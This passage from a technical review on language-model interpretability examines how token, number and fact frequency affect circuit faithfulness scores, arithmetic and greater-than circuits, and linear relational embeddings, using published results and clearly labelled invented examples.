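An error of 0.5 logits changes the ratio by 12.5 percentage points when the full model's logit difference is 4.0, by 50 points when it is 1.0, and by 1,000 points when it is 0.05. Adding prompts does not necessarily make the average more stable. If logit differences arbitrarily close to zero keep occurring and the errors do not shrink with them, the ratio has no finite mean, and the average jumps with each new extreme prompt. The ratio of means avoids this problem as long as the model's mean logit difference is well above zero.

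The two ways of averaging are related by an identity:

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \text{ratio of means} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, m)}{\text{mean of } m}$$

Here Cov(*r*, *m*) is the covariance between the per-prompt ratio and the full model's logit difference. It is positive in the invented example because the circuit does worse where the model is less confident, so the ratio of means (0.91) is above the mean of ratios (0.82). For IOI, Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios was higher, so the circuit's ratio tended to be higher on prompts where GPT-2 small was less confident. This is the opposite of the pattern that would let a high pooled score hide a weak band. But a few very large positive outliers could produce this result on their own, so it is weak evidence about typical prompts.

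Near-zero logit differences may be more common for rare fillers, because a model that recognises a name poorly has less information for separating the two candidates. Pythia-70m's low accuracy on rarer words would fit this explanation, but the four larger Pythia models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band. Accuracy is also only a rough guide to the size of the logit difference, since a model can answer correctly with a large or a small one. If rare fillers do produce smaller logit differences, their per-prompt ratios will scatter more widely even if the circuit's errors are no larger in logits. A researcher could then mistake the effect of small denominators for unfaithfulness in the circuit.

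### Components that respond to token frequency

Some parts of a language model adjust its output to how common each token is, whatever the task. The simplest is a fixed bias in GPT-2's last step. The model rescales its final internal vector to a standard size, adds a learned bias vector *b*, and compares the result with a stored vector *w*<sub>i</sub> for each token *i*. If *h*(*x*) is the rescaled vector for prompt *x*, the token's logit is

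$$z_i(x) = h(x)\cdot w_i + b\cdot w_i$$

The second term raises or lowers each token's logit by the same amount on every prompt. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this term tends to be higher for more frequent words. In GPT-2 small, its rank correlation with word frequency in OpenWebText was 0.78. When they removed the term, the model predicted rare words more often and common words less often.

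They also compared each model's average prediction over 5,000 texts with the word frequencies in the corpus. With the bias, the KL divergence between the two was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2. Without it, the divergence rose to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and 0.34 in GPT-2 medium, but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions, so the larger models must account for word frequency mainly in some other way. The bias matters most in GPT-2 small, the model with the IOI circuit.

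Other adjustments depend on the prompt. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied single neurons in the last MLP block, mainly in Pythia 410M. They took the logarithm of every token's frequency in the Pile, subtracted the average, and treated the result as a direction in logit space. Then they ablated each neuron once normally and once while holding the logits fixed along that direction. For some neurons, holding the logits fixed removed much of the ablation's effect on the model's loss. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

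When Pythia 410M's next-token prediction is uncertain, it moves towards the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess without better information. Token-frequency neurons seem to contribute to this shift, but they don't always put rare words at a disadvantage. When the neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely is more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the output closer to the real frequencies because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

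Stolfo and colleagues also examined entropy neurons, which make the model less confident without favouring any token. These neurons enlarge the final vector in directions that barely affect the logits, and the rescaling step then shrinks everything else. This reduces a logit difference but rarely changes which token comes first. If these neurons were more active for rare fillers, the full model's accuracy would stay about the same, but *m*<sub>k</sub> would fall, and so would the band's weight in the pooled score. Nobody seems to have tested this, but entropy neurons do respond to copying. On repeated text, holding one such neuron in GPT-2 small at its average from before the repetition reduced the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%.

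In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that matter especially for predicting rare tokens. They ablated neurons one at a time in the last MLP block of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and ranked them by how much the loss changed. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had a much larger effect than the trend among the others would predict, but no such group appeared for common tokens. Attention in the layers just before the last MLP block was similar for rare and common tokens (correlation 0.89), and removing any single head had little effect on the rare-token neurons. This suggests that rare and common tokens share attention heads, while rare tokens also rely on some specialised neurons in the last MLP block, although the attention analysis covered only the final two layers.

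The researchers counted tokens as rare if they fell below the 15th percentile of frequency, after discarding the very rarest, which behaved erratically. An earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), used correctly spelled English words below the 50th percentile and found a similar group, 1.7% of the neurons in one Pythia analysis. The group formed gradually during training, and some of its neurons boosted rare tokens while others suppressed them. Both papers measure the loss when the model has to output a rare token, but neither tests what happens when a rare word appears only in the prompt.

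A circuit made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks could easily miss differences in how a model processes common and rare words. The model might use the same edge into the last MLP block for both, but different neurons inside the block. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for specialisation inside components.

### When a frequency offset cancels

The IOI score uses the difference between two logits, which removes anything that affects both equally. Suppose a component adds β log *q*<sub>i</sub> to the logit of each token *i*, where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the token's frequency and β is the strength of the adjustment. For the correct answer *A* and the distractor *B* (the wrong answer in the comparison), the logit difference changes by

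$$\beta \log q_A - \beta \log q_B = \beta \log\frac{q_A}{q_B}$$

If *A* and *B* are equally common, the offset is zero. If β is 0.2 and *A* is 100 times as common as *B*, the offset is about 0.9 logits in favour of the correct answer. If *B* is 100 times as common as *A*, it is about 0.9 logits against the correct answer.

The offset's effect on faithfulness depends on whether the ablation leaves the offset in place. GPT-2's output bias is normally part of both the full model and the ablated one. A token-frequency neuron may lose its effect if researchers ablate the last MLP block. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the neurons kept running, though on altered input. The next table shows both possibilities for an invented circuit that always recovers 80% of a task-related logit difference of 3.0, with offsets of one logit.

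| | Equally common | Answer more common | Answer rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Circuit's, if the offset remains | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Score, if the offset remains | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Circuit's, if the ablation removes the offset | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Score, if the ablation removes the offset | 80% | 60% | 120% |

The circuit does its part of the task equally well in every column, but it looks worse for rare answers if the offset remains and far better if the ablation removes the offset.

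Pooling prompts can completely hide the effect of filler frequency. When every pair of names occurs equally often in both roles, the positive and negative offsets cancel, and the ratio of means is 80% whether or not the offset remains. IOI prompts come close to this balance if the names are drawn at random. The mean of per-prompt ratios over the last two columns, however, would be 77.5% if the offset remains and 90% if it doesn't. Sorting prompts by the answer's frequency alone also removes the balance, because common answers are then mostly paired with rarer distractors, and rare answers with more common ones.

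Filler frequency affects other tasks to different degrees. In the copying task of Makou and colleagues, the model has to rank the correct word above every other word in its vocabulary. A rare word therefore has to rank above many common ones, and the offset does not cancel. In their agreement task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after nouns of varying frequency. The noun's frequency can affect how well the model reads the prompt, but it doesn't change the relative frequency of the two answers.

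### A possible bias in the reference prompts

Mean ablation could itself introduce a frequency effect, though none of the studies discussed here tests this. Suppose a component has one typical activation for common names and another for rare names, a distance *d* apart. If 80% of the names in the reference prompts are common, the average activation is 0.2*d* from the typical value for common names and 0.8*d* from the typical value for rare names. Ablating the component then shifts its activation four times as far on a typical rare-name prompt as on a typical common-name prompt. If these shifts affect the output, the circuit may look less faithful on rare names simply because the ablated components outside it are further from their usual activations.

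Two findings by Miller and colleagues make this plausible. The IOI score rose steadily with the number of reference prompts, so the reference set affects the score, although they changed its size and not its mix of names. Their results on the athlete circuit also show that replacement activations carry information. When they ablated the whole model with averages, it picked the right one of three sports about a third of the time, no better than chance. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations pointed to the other sport.

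Matching the reference prompts to the band would remove the imbalance, but it would also change what the circuit has to explain, since mean and resample ablation preserve whatever the reference prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resample ablation, which preserves them. Similarly, if all the reference names are rare, the ablation preserves the information that a name is rare, which the circuit would have to supply if the reference set were mixed. Makou and colleagues drew their replacement words from the same band as the originals. This guards against the imbalance, but their results can't show how large it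 would have been.

### Which prompts and fillers remain

Researchers may also change the bands' shares before they compute any score. One reason is to keep only the prompts that the full model answers correctly, since a circuit for a task cannot explain a failure to perform it. If the model answers a fraction *a*<sub>k</sub> of band *k* correctly, the band's new share is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k a_k}{\sum_j p_j a_j}$$

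Pythia-70m's accuracy is 30.1% in one band and 67.0% in the other, so if the two bands began with equal numbers of prompts, they would make up 31% and 69% of the prompts left after filtering. For the larger Pythia models, the filter would hardly change the shares. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's IOI prompts, however, it would have cut the share with "the keys" from 15% to about 1%, and a circuit score computed after filtering would barely reflect GPT-2 small's poor performance on that object.

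The filter can also create a frequency effect where none exists. For example, a circuit might contribute exactly 1.0 to the logit difference on every rare prompt and 4.0 on every common one, while the components outside it add normally distributed variation with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. Without the filter, the circuit's score would be 100% in both bands. The filter drops the quarter of rare prompts that have a negative logit difference. On the rare prompts that remain, the random variation is positive on average, so the full model's mean rises from 1.0 to 1.64. The circuit still contributes 1.0, so its score falls to 61%. For common fillers, the filter drops only 0.4% of the prompts and the score stays above 99%.

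Another filter keeps only fillers that are a single token. This favours frequent names, as the earlier figures from Nayeem and Rafiei showed, but it also selects by the gender and race associated with a name. Among 7,469 relatively frequent names, 49.8% of men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of women's names. The share was 47.2% for names associated with non-Hispanic white people and 17.6% for names associated with non-Hispanic Black people. Frequency and length explain only part of these gaps. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for names associated with white people.

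An and Rudinger found a similar advantage for white men's names in GPT-2's tokenizer. Asian names were also quite likely to be single tokens, perhaps because they averaged 4.4 characters, compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic names. A list of single-token names is therefore skewed in several ways, and its rarer names may differ from its common ones in gender or ethnic association as well as frequency. If the circuit's score differs between the rarer and more common names, frequency is only one possible explanation.

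Requiring words to be single tokens also excludes many of the rarest words. Makou and colleagues began with 26,863 single-token words and divided them into five frequency bands. After they restricted the words to lower case, the rarest band had only 97 left, too few to match the word lengths in the other bands, so they analysed it separately. The other four bands span roughly a 150-fold range of frequencies. Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces are in none of the five bands, so the pooled score would be the same whether a circuit handled all of them or none.

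## Number frequency and arithmetic circuits

Much of the concern about filler frequency comes from work on arithmetic, where Razeghi and colleagues found that models trained on the Pile did far better with common numbers than with rarer ones. They measured the accuracy of full models. Later work found circuits for arithmetic and for comparing years but didn't sort the numbers by frequency.

### The gap between common and rare numbers

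Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B and the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. A typical prompt was "Q: What is 24 times 18? A:", preceded by up to 16 solved examples. The first operand was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 problems each for multiplication and addition. In a harder version of both tasks, the symbol # replaced "times" or "plus", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Seven other tasks were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes.

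For each task, they sorted the items by their count in the Pile and computed a performance gap:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

Sorting by the first operand alone put only about ten numbers in each tenth, each paired with 50 second operands. The table gives GPT-J's results with 16 solved examples.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap by count of first operand | Gap by co-occurrence of both operands | Gap by co-occurrence of first operand and answer |
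|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with # | 11.0% | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition with # | 26.2% | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

The largest gap for multiplication was 89.9 points, measured with two examples and the last of these counts. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the model must have been familiar with all of them.

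The conversion tasks gave mixed results. With 16 examples, the accuracy gap based on how often the number and unit co-occur was 82.7 points for minutes to seconds and 58.7 for years to months. It was zero for decades to years because GPT-J answered every question correctly. The gaps are noisy because each task had at most 100 questions, so each tenth being compared contained ten or fewer. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with 16, although overall accuracy hardly changed (28.6% and 28.0%).

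The smaller models were less accurate overall, and the problems they did solve mostly involved frequent numbers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the multiplication test on models of several sizes at different points in training, counting only the text that each model had seen by then. These are the gaps with four solved examples:

| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
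|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 points | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 (final) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap between common and rare numbers grew with model size and training, but part of this growth is a floor effect. A model that can hardly multiply gets both wrong, so it cannot have a large gap. The comparison removes differences in architecture and training data between model sizes, but not differences between the numbers themselves, since the operands were much the same as in the original test.

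### Does the gap show memorisation?

Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well with common and rare operands. But they did not claim that operand frequency causes differences in accuracy, and they acknowledged that other factors might explain the correlation between the two.

Number size is an obvious confound. Small numbers tend to be more common than large ones, and they are also easier to multiply. Tokenisation makes large numbers harder still. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) report in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that GPT-J starts to split numbers into several tokens at 520. The next table shows how the answers differ for five first operands when the second operand runs from 1 to 50.

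| First operand | Answers with four digits | Answers above 520 | Answers ending in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 24 | 50 |
| 23 | 7 | 28 | 5 |
| 24 | 9 | 29 | 10 |
| 97 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

The co-occurrence counts have the same problem. Large answers are rarer than small ones, so a count of how often the first operand and the answer appear together partly measures the answer's size. A small number and its multiple can also appear within five words of each other in a date or a list that involves no multiplication.

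Longhand multiplication gives a rough idea of how much operand size alone could explain. Multiplying 7 by 18 takes about three steps (two single-digit products and a carry), while multiplying 97 by 18 takes about eight. Someone who gets each step right 82% of the time will solve 55% of problems like the first and 20% of problems like the second. This 35-point difference requires no memorised answers, and no other error rate produces a larger one. The most frequent operands probably also include 1 and 10, which require almost no calculation. The comparison is loose because a transformer that answers immediately doesn't multiply in longhand, but it suggests that operand size could explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

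Neighbouring numbers are a better comparison. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate on multiplication problems with 24 than on those with 23, which is less frequent. Size cannot explain this, since the answers for 24 are slightly longer. But 24 also has more divisors and its products are more often round, which could make its problems easier. This is also only one pair, which Razeghi and colleagues chose as an illustration. A convincing control would need many such pairs, matched for digit count, roundness and divisibility.

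Roundness matters because it can let a model use a simple rule instead of a calculation. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and it is the only conversion GPT-J mastered completely. The frequency gap on this conversion was still 38.8 points with two examples in the prompt, but it disappeared with eight. A frequency gap can therefore occur because the model hasn't fully learned a general rule from the prompt, and isn't always a sign that it recalls individual answers.

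If frequency itself causes part of the gap, it could do so through memorised sums or through less precise inputs to a general procedure. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) decoded a number's value almost perfectly from its input embedding (the vector that represents its token) in several models. The remaining imprecision explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. If rarer numbers have less precise embeddings, a model could do worse on them without having memorised anything about the common ones.

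A third mechanism is an output bias towards common digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) confirmed that small leading digits are more common than large ones in the training corpus of an OLMo model, and found that wrong answers lean towards the common digits. Pruning the neurons involved corrected some of the errors. A model with this bias will be right more often when the correct answer contains common digits, whether or not it has seen the sum before.

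Only an intervention on the training data can separate frequency from the properties that accompany it. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes an extreme intervention, in which researchers train models on arithmetic without the number zero and then test them on problems that include it. But zero has special arithmetic rules, and complete absence is different from rarity. Biderman and colleagues used a less extreme intervention to study gender bias. They resumed training from a late checkpoint on the same data, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Swapping two numbers in this way would change their frequencies but not their size or divisibility. It would also put false sums into the training data unless the researchers excluded calculations from the swap.

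### Newer models

None of the work from 2025 and 2026 discussed here repeats the original test on a newer model, and two-digit problems may now be too easy for it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit operands. Even if all the errors fell in the least frequent tenth of problems, the accuracy gap would be only 23 points at 97.7% accuracy and 4 points at 99.6%.

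Accuracy in that work falls for operands with four and six digits, so longer numbers would leave room for a gap. But they would also worsen the confounding, because most long numbers are rare. Tokenisation is a further complication. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), Singh and Strouse (2024) showed that a frontier model's arithmetic accuracy depends on how its tokeniser divides numbers, with systematic errors for each way of dividing them.

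*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in text embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for uses such as search. It inferred each number's frequency from the length of its embedding vector instead of counting numbers in a corpus. Because of this indirect measure and the different kind of model, the result is weak evidence against a frequency effect in models that generate answers.

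### How a model combines heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit behind arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was four tokens long, such as "226 − 68 =", and included no solved examples. Both operands were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to be a single token. For each model, they kept only prompts it answered correctly, and used 100 per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it.

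To find the important components, they ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with its value from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". Then they measured how far this moved probability from the original answer *r* (158) to the other answer *r′* (38):

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

*P* is the probability before the replacement and *P*\* is the probability after it. Either denominator may be tiny, so a few prompts could dominate the average, and those might be the prompts with familiar numbers. However, the most important components were the same when logits were used instead of probabilities, so this is less of a concern.

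In Llama3-8B, three attention heads copy information about the first operand, the operator and the second operand to the last position. Other heads help with particular operations. Multiplication needs 20 heads in total, while each of the other operations needs six. The MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer.

The circuit's faithfulness under mean ablation averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. The metric divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then rescales the result so that the full model scores 1 and a completely ablated model scores 0. It doesn't measure accuracy. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the model answers wrongly, but the ratio before rescaling is still 0.95. The average could therefore be high even if the circuit fails on some rare operands.

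The researchers then examined individual neurons in the MLP blocks. A neuron's activation depends on the prompt, and its fixed output vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness on each operation. They could classify 91% of these neurons as heuristic neurons, which activate when the operands or the answer fit a simple pattern, such as a range, a remainder after division, or a digit in a certain place.

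For "226 − 68 =", one of these neurons, in layer 24, is strongly active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. It cannot single out 158. Here is how it could do so together with two invented digit neurons, if each adds one logit to the answers it favours:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Last digit is 8 | Middle digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
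| 158 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| 168 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |

No neuron has to store the whole sum. The last digit, for example, depends only on the last digits of the operands. Real prompts involve many more neurons, of unequal strength. Some respond to a single operand and pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic type to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they removed neurons whose heuristics fit each prompt's operands and answer. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer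 brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they tested, from step 23,000 onwards.

### Where operand frequency could matter

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the heuristics by numerical pattern and did not relate them to operand frequency. Still, their account makes it less likely that the model mainly relies on a large store of individual sums. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtraction problems, including ones that never occurred in training. Range neurons should also respond almost equally to 23 and 24, so a large difference in how the model handles those two numbers would have to come from other heuristics or from how strongly the neurons respond.

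"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. On average, the failed problems matched more heuristic neurons, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit. This suggests that the errors came from weaker contributions rather than missing neurons. If rare operands follow the same pattern, their circuit would contain the same components as the circuit for common operands, but with smaller effects. This remains a guess until someone sorts the problems by operand frequency.

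Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found a similar result across prompt formats in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. In three Llama 3 models, a small set of neurons contributed to the same calculation whether it appeared as an equation, a word problem or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The failures came from how the shared neurons were activated rather than from a separate circuit. But the faithfulness test left all attention heads and the MLP blocks in the first 16 layers intact, so it could not detect a problem with how early layers represent a rare operand.

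Both studies kept only correctly answered problems. This hardly matters for a model that solves nearly every problem, but Pythia-6.9B solved only 4% of the subtraction problems and GPT-J 9%. The subtraction circuits for these models therefore describe a small minority of the problems, and that minority may include few with rare operands.

No published study seems to have scored an arithmetic circuit separately for common and rare operands. GPT-J would be a natural starting point, because it has a public training corpus, a known circuit and a measured gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. Without solved examples in the prompt, however, its multiplication accuracy was 5.4% and the gap was only 18.0 points. The gaps above 70 points all came from prompts with solved examples. Nikankin and colleagues left such examples out so that the circuit would contain only components for arithmetic.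 A circuit for prompts with examples might also include components that infer the task from them.

### The greater-than circuit

Comparing years is an easier task to study because GPT-2 small does it well. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They combined 120 nouns with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s, and scored the model by the total probability it gave to valid end years minus the total it gave to invalid ones. The full model's mean score was 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points.

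In the circuit, attention heads carry the last two digits of the start year to the end of the sentence, where four late MLP blocks raise the probability of later years. Resample ablation replaced activations outside the circuit with those from prompts whose start year ended in 01. The circuit alone scored 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score.

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps common years whole, including multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century, but splits less common ones such as 1732 into "17" and "32". The task requires a two-digit continuation, so Hanna and colleagues excluded every year that was a single token. Unlike the single-token rule for IOI names, this restriction removes the most common fillers. The circuit's score therefore doesn't cover the years that GPT-2 small saw most often.

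The researchers could not tell whether the circuit compares numbers or uses a lookup table, with the MLP blocks storing the later years for each two-digit number. The late MLP blocks receive representations arranged in year order, which suggests a comparison. But when the researchers removed the linearly extractable year information from the heads' output, the score fell only to 64.7%. The circuit also worked on some other prompts, such as price ranges, but gave wrong answers when the end year came first and the model had to predict the start year.

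Sorting the start years by corpus count could help answer this question. Sorting by the count of the two-digit token, however, would confound frequency with difficulty, because a start year ending in 02 has 97 later years in its century, while one ending in 98 has only one. Comparing centuries with the last two digits held fixed avoids this problem. The prompts for 1132 and 1732 have the same second token and the same valid endings, but 1732 is probably much more common in English web text. A researcher could count phrases such as "in 1732" in OpenWebText, to avoid counting house numbers and prices, and compute the circuit's score for each frequency band.

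If the circuit uses only the last two digits, its score should be similar for both years. A lower score for 1132 would suggest that the full model also uses associations with the complete year, which may come from components outside the circuit. Some of these associations could be stored facts, such as the start and end years of a particular war, so a study would need to count separately how often the two years appear together. The centuries also differ in the events that people write about, and comparing common and rare years within one century would help control for this.

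The result may also depend on the metric. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) reused the task with two measures of faithfulness: the ratio of the circuit's score to the full model's, and whether both gave the same year as their first choice. For a well-documented war, the full model might strongly favour the actual end year while the circuit spreads its probability over all years after the start year. The ratio could then be close to 100% even though their first choices differ. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues kept only prompts with valid predictions, which should exclude very few, since GPT-2 small's first choice was valid for every prompt that Hanna and colleagues tested. Comparing common and rare years would thus avoid the heavy filtering that complicates arithmetic in Pythia and GPT-J.

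## Fact frequency and the internal representation of relations

A model could learn a general rule for adding numbers or comparing years, but it has to learn facts like the capital of France individually from its training data. Frequency should therefore matter more for facts than for arithmetic. Frequency clearly affects accuracy, and it may also affect how the model gets from a subject to the answer.

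### Accuracy on common and rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two question-answering datasets. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if an entity linker found both Dante and Florence in it. The language model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

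The co-occurrence counts were rough. When the researchers checked one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of what was needed. Co-occurrence still explained accuracy better than simpler counts did. The frequency of a single entity, such as Dante or Florence, also correlated with accuracy, but this correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents.

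Human annotators who had the relevant text did best on questions with few relevant documents, so questions about rare facts aren't harder to understand. To test the effect of the documents, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on C4 and one on C4 without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that relevant documents improve accuracy, although the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened the second model's training accordingly. The experiment also removed all the relevant documents, which is a more drastic change than making a common fact rare.

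In the same counts, OpenWebText had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 with the Pile, C4 and BLOOM's English training data. As a substitute for GPT-2's training data, OpenWebText should therefore put facts in roughly the right order of frequency.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a more easily obtained measure, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about 16 relations. The strongest GPT-3 model they tested answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones, barely more than the much smaller GPT-Neo 6B (15%). Popularity made no visible difference for questions about which country something is in, probably because models can often guess the country from the name. A relation can therefore seem insensitive to frequency even if the model hasn't stored the rare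 facts.

Popularity still matters for some newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% of the reference facts for every group.

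### Missing facts and inaccessible facts

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked recall with four questions that left out this context, two of which swapped the subject and the object. The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results when it answered without reasoning first.

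| | Facts from the most viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored and recalled (product of the two) | 84% | 60% |

Missing facts account for only three or four points of the 24-point gap between the two groups. When the model could reason before answering, the gap in recall narrowed from 21 to 12.5 points, which also suggests that it had stored many of the facts it failed to recall.

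However, the storage test was easier to pass than the recall test, because a model had to succeed on only one of the two storage tasks but on all four recall questions, and the article's text may have helped it guess. The results for frontier models also don't carry over to small ones. Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, and the gap in storage between popular and rare facts was much larger in the 4-billion version than in Gemini-3-Pro. Most of the circuits discussed so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, where missing facts are probably still a major cause of errors.

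### How a linear relational embedding works

Accuracy also reveals nothing about how a model gets from the subject to the object. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated this step with a linear relational embedding (LRE), which consists of a matrix and an offset. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let *s* be the model's internal vector at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let *o* be the final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute a complicated function *F*, which the LRE replaces with

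$$o = F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

Each relation has its own LRE, which a researcher estimates and applies as follows:

1. Choose a few example subjects *s*<sub>i</sub> (usually eight) and run the model on a prompt for each. Compute the Jacobian *J*<sub>i</sub>, a matrix that shows how much each element of *o* changes when each element of *s* changes slightly.
2. Average the results to get *W* = mean of *J*<sub>i</sub> and *b* = mean of (*F*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) − *J*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>).
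3. For a new subject, compute β*Ws* + *b* and convert the result into a token with the model's own output layer. The scaling factor β is necessary because the averaged matrix understates how strongly the answer depends on the subject.

A version with single numbers instead of vectors shows where the approximation can fail. Suppose *F*(*s*) = *s*², the two examples are *s* = 1 and *s* = 2, and β = 1. The slopes are 2 and 4, with mean *W* = 3, and the offsets are −1 and −4, with mean *b* = −2.5. For a new subject at *s* = 1.5, the LRE gives 2.0, close to the true value of 2.25. At *s* = 4, it gives 9.5, but the true value is 16. The function is the same in both cases, and the LRE fails at 4 only because 4 is far from the examples.

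Researchers use two measures of an LRE's quality:

- LRE faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the model have the same top prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.
- Causality is a test of whether the model's answers change as the LRE implies. The researcher runs the LRE in reverse to find the change in *s* that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", makes that change inside the model, and records how often the answer switches.

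LRE faithfulness compares the model with a fitted linear map and, unlike circuit faithfulness, involves no ablation. A circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly for a relation with low LRE faithfulness, because a circuit's components can compute non-linear functions.

### Co-occurrence and linear structure

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues asked whether relations have better LREs when their subjects and objects appear together more often in the training data. They tested 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital and a person's mother. For OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, they fitted LREs at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and counted how often each subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence up to each point. For GPT-J, they used the final model and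 the number of documents in the Pile that contain both.

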